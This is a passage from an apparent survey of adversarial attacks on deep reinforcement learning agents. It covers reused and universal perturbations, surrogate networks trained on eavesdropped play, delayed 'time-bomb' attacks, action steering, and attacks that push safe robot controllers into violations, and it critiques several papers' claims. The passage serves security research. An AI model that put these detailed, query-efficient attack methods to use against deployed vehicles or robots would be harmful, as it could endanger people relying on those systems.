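Random noise had to be much larger to have a similar effect. Kos and Song drew a number between 0 and $\beta$ for each pixel. With $\beta$ at 0.02 or less the agent played almost normally, while at 0.05 or more its performance fell severely. Because the noise was all positive, it also brightened the image, by 0.025 on average when $\beta$ was 0.05. Noise that averages zero might therefore have a somewhat different effect, but this is unlikely to account for the gap between 0.001 and 0.05.

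They also tried to time the attack better, using the A3C network's estimate of each state's value. The attacker perturbed a frame only when this estimate was above 1.4, aiming to disrupt the agent when it was close to earning a reward. This attack used about 120 perturbations per episode and was much more effective than perturbing every tenth frame and leaving the others alone, which used 125.

The value may not fully explain this advantage. A high value means that the game is going well, even if the next action doesn't matter. In Pong, for example, the value should be high when the ball has already passed the opponent and the agent can no longer affect the point. The perturbations were also spaced differently, since those on every tenth frame are isolated, whereas a value that rises and falls gradually would produce runs of attacked frames. Sun and colleagues needed at least two wrong moves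 to make a Pong agent miss, so runs of perturbations could do more damage even if the runs were timed at random.

Kos and Song also continued training the agent on perturbed frames. Training with enough random noise or FGSM made it more resistant to FGSM, including perturbations larger or smaller than those used in training. They then mapped which action the agent chose as they moved an input along the FGSM direction and a random direction. Neighboring points on the map often had different actions, and the extra training did not make the map smoother. This might help explain why a perturbation computed from an earlier frame still works, since many small shifts change the action. However, A3C samples its actions at random according to their probabilities, and each point shows the most common action in only seven samples, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

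### Averaging the first frames of an episode

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested reuse on DQNs playing Pong, the racing game Enduro and the driving simulator TORCS. An earlier version of the paper, which Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) published under the same title, contains the proofs and some further results. Their "online sequential attack" has four steps:

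1. The attacker lets the agent play $k$ frames normally and saves its inputs.
2. For each saved input, it computes the gradient of a loss that favours the action with the lowest Q-value.
3. It averages these gradients, keeps only the signs and multiplies them by $\epsilon$.
4. It adds the resulting perturbation to every later input in the episode.

In a variant, the attacker uses only the 20% of saved frames whose Q-values vary most between actions.

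An attacker with the victim's weights can compute the gradients directly. One that can only send inputs to the network and read the Q-values can estimate each derivative by changing one pixel slightly in both directions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{L(s+\delta e_i) - L(s-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the small change and $e_i$ selects pixel $i$. This method takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for an 84 by 84 image. To reduce the number of queries, Pan and colleagues start with randomly chosen pixels, then test the neighbours of those with large derivatives, and repeat this in rounds. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the search took about 1,230 queries per image with 10 rounds and about 5,930 with 100.

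Reuse saves far more queries because the attacker estimates gradients for only a few images. The table gives the TORCS agent's total reward over its first 500 frames with $\epsilon = 0.05$. Each query total is the number of queries per image multiplied by the number of images, and excludes the few extra queries needed to rank the frames.

| Frames used to compute the perturbation | Queries | Reward |
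|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 571.4 |
| Every frame, with a new perturbation each time | 7,056,000 | 11.9 |
| First 10 | 141,120 | 9.4 |
| First 60 | 846,720 | 27.4 |
| 12 of the first 60, most varied Q-values | 169,344 | 30.3 |
| 12 of the first 60, least varied Q-values | 169,344 | 302.5 |
| 2 of the first 10, most varied Q-values | 28,224 | 400.8 |
| 2 of the first 10, least varied Q-values | 28,224 | 571.6 |
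| 12 of the first 60, most varied, sampled pixels only | about 71,000 | 28.7 |

A perturbation computed from the first ten frames did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame, with 2% of the queries. Its direction mattered as well as its size, since a random perturbation with the same limit left the reward at about 580. The limit of 0.05 is large, though, at almost 13 grey levels, or 50 times the $\epsilon$ that Kos and Song used.

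The rewards for $k = 10$ and $k = 60$ are not directly comparable, because the agent drives normally until the attacker has collected its frames. The agent usually averages a little over one point per frame, so it could earn more than 27 points in 60 frames. The higher reward with $k = 60$ may therefore only reflect the later start of the attack.

Choosing frames by their Q-values had no overall benefit in this test. The 12 most varied frames worked far better than the 12 least varied, but using the first ten frames took fewer queries, let the attack begin sooner and left the car with less reward. Choosing two frames out of ten saved queries but made the attack much weaker.

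Reusing a perturbation worked less well on the Atari games. Pan and colleagues computed one from the 12 most varied of the first 60 frames, estimating the derivative for only a sample of the pixels. In Pong, the agent scored 6 over 500 frames without an attack, −13 with a new perturbation for every frame and −9 with the reused one. In Enduro, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.005, the three scores were 43, 2 and 27. Doubling $\epsilon$ lowered the score with the reused perturbation to 11. The attack with the reused perturbation started only after the first 60 frames, but this doesn't explain the difference in Enduro, where the agent would earn only about 5 points in 60 frames at its average rate without an attack. Sampling pixels may have contributed, since Pan and colleagues estimated the derivative for every pixel when they computed a new perturbation for every frame.

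Xiao and colleagues found that the best number of frames, $k$, depends on the game. Ten frames were enough for a strong attack on Pong, but 160 worked better than 10 or 60 on Enduro. They report that for every task, some value of $k$ gave a reasonably strong attack. However, an attacker would have to choose $k$ in advance, and a bad choice leads to either a weak perturbation or a long wait.

Pan and colleagues also used the method to design a printed patch, which can't change from frame to frame. They attacked a small wheeled robot controlled by a DQN that could make it go forward, turn left or turn right. They optimised the patch over random changes of brightness, contrast and rotation so that it would still work despite printing and imperfect placement. With the patch directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded at 55% of viewing angles when they knew the network's weights and 50%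 when they could only query it. In four other positions, the success rates were between 29% and 48%. These results show that a fixed perturbation can work outside software, but the success rates don't measure how much reward the robot would lose during a run.

### Which frames are worth attacking

Xiao and colleagues use their Corollary 3 to justify choosing frames with varied Q-values. It states that if the Q-values at step $t_1$ have at least as large a variance as those at step $t_2$, attacking at $t_1$ leaves the agent with an expected return no higher than attacking at $t_2$. The corollary is false as stated. The table shows two pairs of states in which the higher-variance state can be the worse choice for the attacker.

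| Q-values | Variance | Loss if the agent takes the second action listed | Loss if the agent takes the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, −5 | 11.8 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In the first state, one terrible action produces nearly all the variance. If an attack pushes the agent to its second choice, the agent loses only 0.1 in the first state but 1 in the second. The first state would be the better target if the attack could always force the worst action. The claim would still be false, though, because the third state has a higher variance than the fourth but a smaller loss from its worst action.

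The proof also assumes that the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is larger at the step with the larger variance, which the corollary doesn't state. Its conclusion that the attacked action loses more at that step follows if the attack forces the worst action there, but not necessarily if it causes a smaller mistake. Discounting is also a problem, because with $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss a hundred steps after the start of the comparison counts for only 37% as much as the same loss at the start. A late step with high variance can therefore be a worse target than an early one with low variance.

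The corollary also doesn't cover how the online sequential attack uses these frames. The attack computes gradients at some steps and adds the resulting perturbation at others, whereas the corollary compares attacks at two different steps. Even a correct version would therefore not prove that gradients from high-variance frames produce the best perturbation for later frames.

High-variance frames were nevertheless much more useful than low-variance ones in TORCS. This may be because when all the Q-values are nearly equal, the input has little effect on the differences between them, so the gradient contains little information about how to change the action. Variance may be a reasonable guide for choosing frames, but the evidence for it is experimental.

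### Perturbations prepared before the game

An attacker can also compute a perturbation from one episode and apply it from the first frame of the next. A perturbation meant to work on many different inputs is called universal. Once the attacker has one, applying it requires no gradients and no record of the current game.

Hussenot and colleagues recorded an episode of normal play and averaged the gradients over it, using the formula above. They differentiated only with respect to the newest frame, then added the resulting pattern to every frame as it arrived. They attacked DQNs and Rainbow agents, an improved type of DQN, playing Space Invaders, Pong, Air Raid and HERO.

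The constant pattern had to be about 7.5 times as large as newly computed perturbations. Hussenot and colleagues measure $\epsilon$ in grey levels and scale the $L_2$ limit so that it allows an average change of about $\epsilon$ per pixel. An $\epsilon$ of 0.2 was generally enough for new perturbations to reduce an agent to the level of random play, while the constant pattern needed about 1.5, or 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They still considered a perturbation of this size imperceptible.

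Against Rainbow in Space Invaders, a constant $L_2$ pattern with an $\epsilon$ of 1 reduced the agent to random play, but constant $L_\infty$ patterns were ineffective. This is probably because the $L_2$ pattern concentrates on pixels with a large average derivative, where the derivative's sign is consistent across the episode. The $L_\infty$ pattern changes every pixel by the same amount, including those where the average is close to zero and its sign doesn't reliably predict the sign in the next frame.

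$L_\infty$ patterns can work with a different method of computing them. Tekgul adapted one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had developed for image classifiers. The attacker copies the victim's network, records one episode and keeps the states where the softmax probabilities of the actions vary at least as much as average. It begins with a perturbation of zero and goes through these states in turn. If the current perturbation already changes the action, the attacker moves on. If not, it finds the smallest addition that does, using the step

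$$\Delta r = \frac{|\Delta Q|}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\, w$$

where $\Delta Q$ is the gap between the two actions' Q-values and $w$ is the gradient of that gap. This step would exactly close the gap if the network were linear. The attacker repeats it as needed, adds the result to the universal perturbation and cuts any value that exceeds $\epsilon$ back to the limit. It keeps going through the recorded states until the perturbation changes the action in 95% of them or it reaches a maximum number of passes.

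The two versions mentioned earlier are UAP-S, which has a separate pattern for each of the four frames in the stack, and UAP-O, which has one pattern for all four. A third attack, OSFW(U), applies the averaging method of Xiao and colleagues to frames from a recorded episode instead of the current one. The table gives results for undefended DQNs with an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. Scores are averages over ten episodes.

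| Attack | Preparation, Pong | Time during play, Pong | Pong score | Freeway score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM, new for every input | none | 1.3 ms per input | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the current episode's first frames | none | 5.3 s, once per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per input | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms per input | −21.0 | 2.1 |
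| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms per input | −19.8 | 4.0 |

All the attacks brought scores close to the worst possible, so this test can't show small differences in their strength. At smaller limits, FGSM was the most effective. UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every Atari test once $\epsilon$ reached 0.004, and Tekgul considers UAP-O effective from 0.006.

At 60 frames a second, the attacker had about 16 milliseconds per frame, and FGSM was fast enough for this on Tekgul's hardware. Averaging the current episode's first frames took 5.3 seconds of calculation, so the attacker would have to freeze the game or wait for many states before attacking. The attacker can avoid this delay by doing the calculation in an earlier episode. Calculating in advance also makes slow methods practical, such as the iterated attacks of Ali and colleagues, which took around 100 milliseconds per input on an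 ordinary processor.

The more important advantage over FGSM is that an attacker using UAP-O can add the same pattern to each frame as it arrives, without accessing the agent's memory. However, the pattern cancels out in any unit that compares successive frames. UAP-S can affect such units, but only if each frame stays in the same position in the stack, which doesn't happen in a standard DQN. Tekgul describes a victim that builds a state at every fourth observation, so each frame may belong to only one stack.

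### One pattern for each action

A single fixed pattern can disrupt an agent, but it can't make the agent turn left at one moment and right at the next. Hussenot and colleagues therefore prepared one pattern for each action. They named the method CopyCAT in a later version of their paper. During play, a second agent chooses an action, and the attacker adds the matching pattern to the newest frame.

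They trained the patterns on 25 episodes played by the victim and 25 by the agent whose behaviour they wanted to impose. The second set matters because a successful attack changes the situations the victim reaches, so recordings of its normal play no longer represent what it will see. They also added random changes of up to 50 grey levels to the older frames during training, so the patterns had to work regardless of which ones the attacker had added at previous steps.

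The victim was a DQN and the second agent was Rainbow, which generally plays better. Under attack, more than 95% of the DQN's actions matched Rainbow's choices, and the DQN's scores in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid rose to Rainbow's level. This improvement is good evidence that the attack controlled the DQN, because random disruption would be very unlikely to improve its play.

Training penalised the size of these patterns but set no fixed limit on it. One example changed a pixel by as much as 75 of 255 grey levels, although most of its values were close to zero. Hussenot and colleagues judged that the patterns would not affect a human player, but did not test this. They also obtained Rainbow-level play in Space Invaders by computing a new perturbation for every frame, with an $\epsilon$ of about 1.5. The $L_2$ size of the example pattern corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 4.2, so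 reuse made steering quicker but used a larger perturbation.

### When reuse helps and when it fails

Fixed perturbations have sometimes done more damage than new ones of the same size. Korkmaz found this in several games with the elastic-net attack described earlier, most clearly in JamesBond. But the advantage depends on the method. With the standard Carlini and Wagner attack, replacing new perturbations with a fixed one from a random state raised the impact from 0.65 to 0.96 in CrazyClimber, but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.12 in BankHeist and from 0.88 to 0.65 in RoadRunner.

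The gains don't show that an attacker needs information from earlier frames. In JamesBond, the fixed perturbation did more harm because it kept pushing the agent towards the same action, and an attacker that planned for the lowest return could do that from the current state alone. In most tests by Tekgul and by Hussenot and colleagues, reuse made the attack faster and access easier, but the attack was no stronger than a new perturbation with the same limit. Walker2d, a simulated walking task with a PPO agent, was an exception, as UAP-S lowered the return more than FGSM once $\epsilon$ reached 0.12. Both attacks there tried to lower the agent's estimate of the state's value, which doesn't necessarily lead to a worse action, so FGSM may have been a weak baseline.

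An attacker can also use an old perturbation as the starting point for a new one. *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) applies this to attacks that use a genetic algorithm to select which pixels to change. It tests three ways of transferring information between frames, on four types of agent and six Atari games. The transfers often reduced computing time to nearly zero, but they involved a trade-off between their complexity and the strength of the attack.

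How well reuse works depends on how closely the recorded frames resemble the later ones. Tekgul tested this by applying the simple averaging method to a classifier of unrelated photographs. With a perturbation limit of 10 on images whose largest values were around 250, the method changed at most 30% of the classifier's answers, compared with a published figure of 78% for the method behind UAP-S. Games are much more repetitive, especially when a trained agent plays them the same way each time. Even so, averaging the first frames of an episode had a highly variable effect on an A2C agent in Breakout, whose behaviour differed between episodes. For a PPO agent in Freeway, the first frames did not contain enough information for the rest of the game.

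The damage a fixed perturbation can do also depends on the task. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested universal perturbations on robot controllers trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, not on DQNs. In the Can task, a standard controller succeeded in 72% of attempts under random noise and 2% under a universal perturbation computed for it. In the Lift task, the same type of controller fell from 100% to 77%. A perturbation that only sometimes changes a controller's movements is less likely to make it fail if it can make several wrong movements and still finish the task.

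## Using recorded play against a hidden network

An attacker who can't read the victim's weights can't compute its gradients, and estimating them takes hundreds or thousands of queries per image. The attacker can instead train a surrogate network on recordings of the victim's play, which pair each input with the action the victim chose, and use the surrogate's gradients in place of the victim's. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. In some experiments, these attacks do about as much damage as attacks computed on an agent trained in the game itself, while in others they do little more damage than random noise.

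### From recordings to gradients

Suppose the attacker has $N$ recorded inputs $s_t$ and the actions $a_t$ that the victim took. The simplest surrogate is a classifier $\hat\pi$ with weights $\phi$ that learns to predict those actions by minimising

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

During play, the attacker applies FGSM to the surrogate, using the surrogate's preferred action as the label, and adds the resulting perturbation to the victim's input. Pan and colleagues also describe an attack that works this way.

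Under the linear approximation, a perturbation computed from the surrogate has only a fraction of the effect of one computed from the victim's weights. This fraction is the agreement score used earlier for outdated perturbations, with the surrogate's gradient in place of the old one. In the Pong illustration, an attacker with the victim's weights needed an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0007 to change the action. An attacker using a surrogate with an agreement score of 0.3 would need about 0.0024.

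A surrogate can predict the victim's actions well and still have a low agreement score. The recordings contain only unaltered frames, and two networks can choose the same action on all of them but react differently to small changes in those frames.

Huang and colleagues had already shown that perturbations transfer between separately trained agents, but their attacker could play the game. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, notes that transfer is more likely when both agents learned similar tasks. An attacker who has only recordings of play must use them to train an agent on a similar task.

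### What an eavesdropper can record

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who can't play the game. Their example is a vehicle that sends camera images over a wireless network to a server, where the agent chooses an action and sends it back on a separate channel. Encryption might hide some of these signals. All the attackers can intercept and alter the observations, but they differ in what else they can record.

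| Recorded signals | Surrogate | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | "psychic" | the next frame |
| Observations and rewards | "assessor" | the discounted sum of later rewards |
| Observations and actions | "imitator" | the victim's action |
| All three | any of these | as above, with better timing of attacks |

The victims were DQN and PPO agents playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. To train each surrogate, Inkawhich and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps, went through them 30 times in batches of 64, and repeated this with new recordings until they reached 2.5 million iterations. If an iteration means one batch, each surrogate took about 53 sets of recordings, or 5.3 million steps. That is nearly 100 hours of play at 15 decisions a second.

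They then perturbed every input and averaged the victim's score over ten episodes. For comparison, they trained a separate agent in the game and used it to compute perturbations, as Huang and colleagues had done. The imitator's perturbations did about as much damage as this agent's in all four games, against both DQN and PPO, although the imitator had a different architecture from the victims. The assessor's perturbations generally required a larger $\epsilon$ to do the same damage. The psychic did worse in most games but roughly matched the imitator in Breakout.

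One-step attacks generally worked better than the momentum method, the reverse of what Dong and colleagues found for image classifiers. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. An attack that closely fits one network's gradients may transfer less well to a network trained with a different loss.

An attacker who records all three signals can also choose when to attack. A variant of the psychic predicts the next frame for every possible action, and the assessor estimates the value of each predicted frame. The attacker perturbs the input only when these values differ widely, which is similar to the rule Lin and colleagues use. This worked much better than attacking at random times, but less well than using the Q-values of an agent trained in the game. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the assessor's unreliable estimates.

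### Surrogates trained for a different task

The psychic has no output for actions and learns nothing directly about rewards, yet its perturbations harm the victim. A surrogate therefore doesn't have to copy the victim's policy. FGSM needs only the signs of the derivatives, so a network trained for another purpose can act as the surrogate if its output depends on the same parts of the image as the victim's, and in a similar way.

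Recorded frames also indirectly show the victim's actions. In Breakout, the paddle's movement between frames shows what the victim did, so a network that predicts the next frame must learn something about how the victim responds to the ball. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the psychic's success in Breakout to the lack of other unpredictable movement. In Pong, the psychic must also predict the opponent's paddle.

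Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, show some of the differences between the networks. In Seaquest, the imitator's map looked most like the victim's. The assessor responded less to the player's submarine and more to the objects around it that could bring rewards, while the psychic responded to everything that moved. This ordering broadly matches the strength of the attacks, but the maps are illustrations and don't measure how closely the networks' gradients agree.

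A detail of the method shows how different these attacks are. For a network that predicts numbers, the loss is zero when its own output serves as the correct answer, and so is the gradient. Inkawhich and colleagues get around this by adding a small constant $c$ to the target. For a squared loss with outputs $f_i$, the gradient is then

$$\nabla_s J = -2c\sum_i \nabla_s f_i(s)$$

If $c$ is positive, raising the loss means lowering the sum of the outputs. The assessor's perturbation therefore makes the position look less valuable, and the psychic's darkens the predicted next frame. Neither perturbation targets a particular wrong action, but a perturbation that hides or displaces the ball might still mislead any network that tracks it.

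### Predicting the victim's next actions

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, trained a surrogate to predict the victim's next action, or its next ten, from the current observation and a sequence of past observations and actions. They used 500 recorded episodes and had no access to the game or knowledge of how the victim had learned. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy on unseen data from DQN agents.

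| Game | Accuracy, next action | Accuracy, next ten actions | Past steps used, one action / ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% | 83% | 50 / 50 |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% | 10 / 5 |
| Pong | 97% | 97% | 2 / 10 |

They chose the number of past steps by training briefly with each length from 0 to 50 and keeping the length that gave the most accurate surrogate. For CartPole, the search chose the maximum of 50 steps, even though the game's four inputs already give the position and speed of the cart and pole, which is all a player needs. This doesn't establish that the victim's decisions depend on such a long history, because the extra steps may have helped the surrogate learn faster without containing anything the victim used.

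The attacker waits until it has recorded enough steps and then perturbs only the newest observation. This is more realistic than an attack on the whole stack, but the surrogate is trained only on situations that arise in normal play. Its predictions become less reliable once wrong moves take the victim into unfamiliar situations. Zhao and colleagues saw their attacks weaken over time. They also point out that recordings of a good player contain few bad moves, so the attacker can't easily tell which wrong action would do the most harm.

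### Changing an action after a delay

A surrogate that predicts ten actions also lets an attacker target one of the later actions. Zhao and colleagues call this a time-bomb attack. The attacker perturbs only the observation at step $t$ and tries to change the action at step $t+n$. An attacker might want this delay to get away before a vehicle crashes.

In a later, shorter version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues give success rates for each delay from 0 to 9 steps. They trained the surrogate on a DQN's play and used it to attack agents trained with A2C and Rainbow. The last column averages their results for delays of 1 to 9 steps.

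| Game | Victim | Method | Immediate action changed | Later action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Rainbow | FGSM | 57% | 16% |
| Pong | Rainbow | PGD | 62% | 14% |
| Pong | A2C | FGSM | 61% | 62% |
| Pong | A2C | PGD | 68% | 65% |
| Space Invaders | Rainbow | FGSM | 57% | 9% |
| Space Invaders | Rainbow | PGD | 93% | 74% |
| Space Invaders | A2C | FGSM | 89% | 79% |
| Space Invaders | A2C | PGD | 70% | 84% |

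The results for Rainbow are more relevant to DQNs. Three of the four attacks on Rainbow changed a later action in only 9% to 16% of attempts, while the fourth, PGD in Space Invaders, did so in 74%. The perturbations were also very large, since an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 allows each pixel to change by about 77 grey levels, 300 times the smallest limit used by Huang and colleagues.

It's also doubtful that the attacker controlled the timing. One changed action can alter the course of the game, so that many later actions differ anyway. If a Pong agent used its six actions equally often, the actions in two unrelated games would differ at the same step 83% of the time. The success rates against A2C hardly vary with the delay, which fits this explanation. A comparison with equally large random noise would help settle this, but the reported success rates don't include one.

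### The dispute over random noise

Zhao and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD attacks computed on their surrogate with Gaussian noise of the same $L_2$ size. In CartPole, the attacks changed the victim's action more often than noise did but hardly reduced the score any further. Scores in Pong and Space Invaders were also similar under noise and the attacks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use random noise as a baseline.

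The first version of the paper extends this criticism to earlier attacks in general, although none of its experiments uses the victim's weights. The later version mostly limits the criticism to attackers without access to the weights. In experiments that did use them, noise had been much weaker, as the table shows.

| Study | Source of the perturbation | Size of perturbation | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
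| Kos and Song | victim's weights | FGSM at 0.001 per pixel | similar harm only at much larger sizes |
| Korkmaz | weights of an ordinary double DQN | same $L_2$ norm | impact of 0.03 to 0.08, against up to 1.00 for attacks |
| Zhao and colleagues, CartPole | recorded play | same $L_2$ norm | fewer changed actions, similar loss of score |
| Zhao and colleagues, Atari | recorded play | same $L_2$ norm | similar loss of score |

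Access to the victim's weights explains part of the difference, because it lets the attacker follow the true gradient, which a surrogate only approximates. For $n$ inputs of equal influence, noise with random signs typically has an effect $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than FGSM. CartPole has four inputs, so noise has half the effect of FGSM, and a surrogate whose gradient has an agreement below 0.5 with the victim's would do worse than typical noise. In an 84 by 84 image, noise has 1/84 of the effect of FGSM, so a surrogate with an agreement of 0.1 should have about eight times the effect of noise. Imperfect gradients alone can't explain the Atari results unless the surrogate's gradients were almost unrelated to the victim's.

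The size of the perturbations probably matters more there. Zhao and colleagues report that an $L_2$ norm of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, while the Space Invaders agent required at least 4.0. Spread over one frame, these norms change each pixel by about 0.01 and 0.05, or 10 and 50 times the $\epsilon$ at which Kos and Song's FGSM succeeded. If noise of that size already ruins the agent's play, a better direction can't lower the score much further.

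Ordinary agents can be this fragile. Inkawhich and colleagues found that small amounts of uniform noise seriously harmed their agents, which they attribute to the lack of natural variation in Atari images. But Kos and Song's A3C agent played almost normally with noise whose typical size was slightly above the 0.01 that defeated Zhao and colleagues' Pong agent.

The choice of success measure also matters, because an attack can change more actions without lowering the score further if the agent recovers from isolated mistakes, as agents often do. Zhao and colleagues' results varied widely between runs, depending on where the attack began, so 20 runs might not reveal a moderate advantage. Noise doesn't depend on predictions, so it doesn't weaken when the game reaches situations that weren't recorded.

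Inkawhich and colleagues separated the effect of their attacks from that of noise by attacking only agents trained to withstand uniform noise. The surrogate attacks still caused large losses. This is good evidence that recorded play helps an attacker choose the direction of a perturbation, and that the damage isn't merely a reaction to noisy images. But it doesn't show that a surrogate attack beats noise on an ordinary DQN when the perturbation is large enough for noise to be effective too.

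### Demonstrations of safe robot controllers

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks based on noise, surrogates and access to the weights on the same victims. The victims use a form of PPO that learns to earn rewards while keeping safety violations below a limit. Unlike DQNs, they output continuous controls such as steering instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. In the simulated tasks, their observations are sensor readings, not stacks of screen images.

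The attacker's only information about the victim is 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, or 6,000 steps in the car and drone tasks. The attacker can also practise in a matching environment that gives it the task's rewards, an advantage that the eavesdroppers of Inkawhich and colleagues lack. It trains three networks:

- A dynamics model $f$ learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
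- A surrogate policy $\hat\pi$ learns the task in the matching environment.
- A danger score $\hat c$ learns to distinguish observations in the safe recordings from those the surrogate reaches while practising.

During the attack, these networks form a chain. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

$$\hat c\big(f(o_t,\; \hat\pi(o_t+\delta))\big)$$

The attacker uses the surrogate to predict which action a perturbed observation would trigger, the dynamics model to predict the result of that action from the true observation, and the danger score to rate that result. It improves $\delta$ over 25 gradient steps without sending any test inputs to the victim. It needs the recordings only for training, and each perturbation depends only on the current observation.

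The table gives the average number of safety violations per episode at $\epsilon = 0.10$. In the last column, the attacker uses the same danger score and dynamics model, but with the victim's own network instead of the surrogate. The surrogate results are averages over 50 episodes, and the others are averages over 20.

| Task | No attack | Uniform noise | Surrogate | Victim's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
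| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

When the attacker had the network's weights, the attack beat noise in all four tasks. It still beat noise in three of them when the attacker used the surrogate instead, but in DroneRun noise caused about twice as many violations, so an attack that is far stronger than noise with full access can be weaker without it. Across five tasks with three limits each, the surrogate attack beat the random baselines in 12 of 15 cases.

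Much of this damage would not have shown up in the total reward. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the largest perturbations raised the average safety cost from 0.01 to 11.93 but lowered the reward only from 256.5 to 246.7. A comparison of rewards might not have shown that the attack did more damage than noise.

Fan and colleagues' attack also worked with recordings of a different controller trained for the same task. The resulting safety cost was a median of 1.03 times the cost with recordings of the victim itself. This supports the finding that a surrogate can be useful without closely copying its target, although the attacker's practice in the matching environment may account for much of the success.

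They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The surrogate attack drove it off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while uniform noise with the same limit never did so in five runs. An attack using the victim's weights succeeded in all five runs. The attacker altered the numbers that the robot's software had extracted from the camera image, along with the values for its speed and turning rate, so the test doesn't show that changing the physical scene would work.

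### How much recorded play is enough

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, used recordings of 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of CartPole, including the rewards, to start training a surrogate Q-network. The training loss combines the Bellman error with a penalty that applies unless the recorded action's Q-value exceeds those of the other actions by a margin. The surrogate then continued learning in a copy of the game.

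With 1,000 recorded steps, an FGSM attack with an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 on this surrogate changed a DQN's action 3 times per 500-step episode. The number rose to 78 with 2,500 recorded steps and 175 with 5,000, which is still only about a third of the DQN's actions. Longer recordings also increased the number of changed actions for the A2C and PPO agents. Behzadan and Hsu did not test random noise.

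In another experiment, they used the surrogate's Q-values to decide when to force the worst action. With 5,000 recorded steps, about 7 forced actions lowered the DQN's score of 500 by 491 points. With 1,000 steps, about 11 forced actions lowered it by 486. This test assumes that every attempt to force an action succeeds, which is doubtful given their FGSM results. Still, it suggests that an attacker with even a short recording and a copy of the game can learn when mistakes matter.

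Recordings may also be more useful to an attacker who knows how the victim was trained. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) first identify the likely training algorithm from the victim's sequence of actions, then train a copy with an algorithm from the same family. They report that the copies matched up to 97% of the victims' behaviour and made adversarial examples transfer better. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that perturbations transfer best between agents trained with the same algorithm.

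The table compares what the attackers recorded and what they gained.

| Study | Recorded | Amount | Access to a copy of the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Hsu | observations, actions, rewards | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | yes | 3 to 175 changed DQN actions per 500 steps |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, imitator | observations, actions | sets of 100,000 steps | no | damage similar to that from an agent trained in the game |
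| Inkawhich and colleagues, psychic | observations | sets of 100,000 steps | no | usually weaker, but similar in Breakout |
| Zhao and colleagues | observations, actions | 500 episodes | no | accurate predictions, but score losses similar to noise |
| Fan and colleagues | observations, actions | 20 episodes | yes | more safety violations than noise in 12 of 15 cases |

The two attackers with the shortest recordings could also practise the task, which probably made up for some of the missing data. Inkawhich and colleagues could not practise it and may have recorded a thousand times as many steps. Since the tasks and victims also differ, these studies can't show how many recorded steps an hour of practice would replace.

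## Attackers that remember the episode

An attacker can also keep a record during the game and use it to choose each new perturbation. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* makes the strongest case for this, claiming that attacks that ignore the past fail to reduce the agent's reward effectively. In its DQN experiments, however, good attackers without memory generally do about as well as the attacker with memory when they have the victim's weights. The attacker with memory does clearly better when the weights are hidden, but the experiments don't establish that memory is the reason.

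### Learned attackers without memory

FGSM doesn't plan ahead, so a better comparison is with attackers that learn which mistakes hurt the agent most over a whole game but compute each perturbation from the current input alone.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) divides this work between two components. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a direction to shift the victim's action probabilities. An "actor" then uses the victim's network to find the perturbation that shifts them as far as possible in that direction. The director's reward is the negative of the victim's, so over many episodes it learns which shifts lead to the worst outcomes for the victim. For a DQN, the director is in effect choosing a target action, which is much easier to learn than setting every pixel value.

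This method, PA-AD, needs the victim's weights. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that an optimal director produces an optimal attack. That attack uses no memory, which is consistent with the earlier proof that a memoryless attacker can be optimal.

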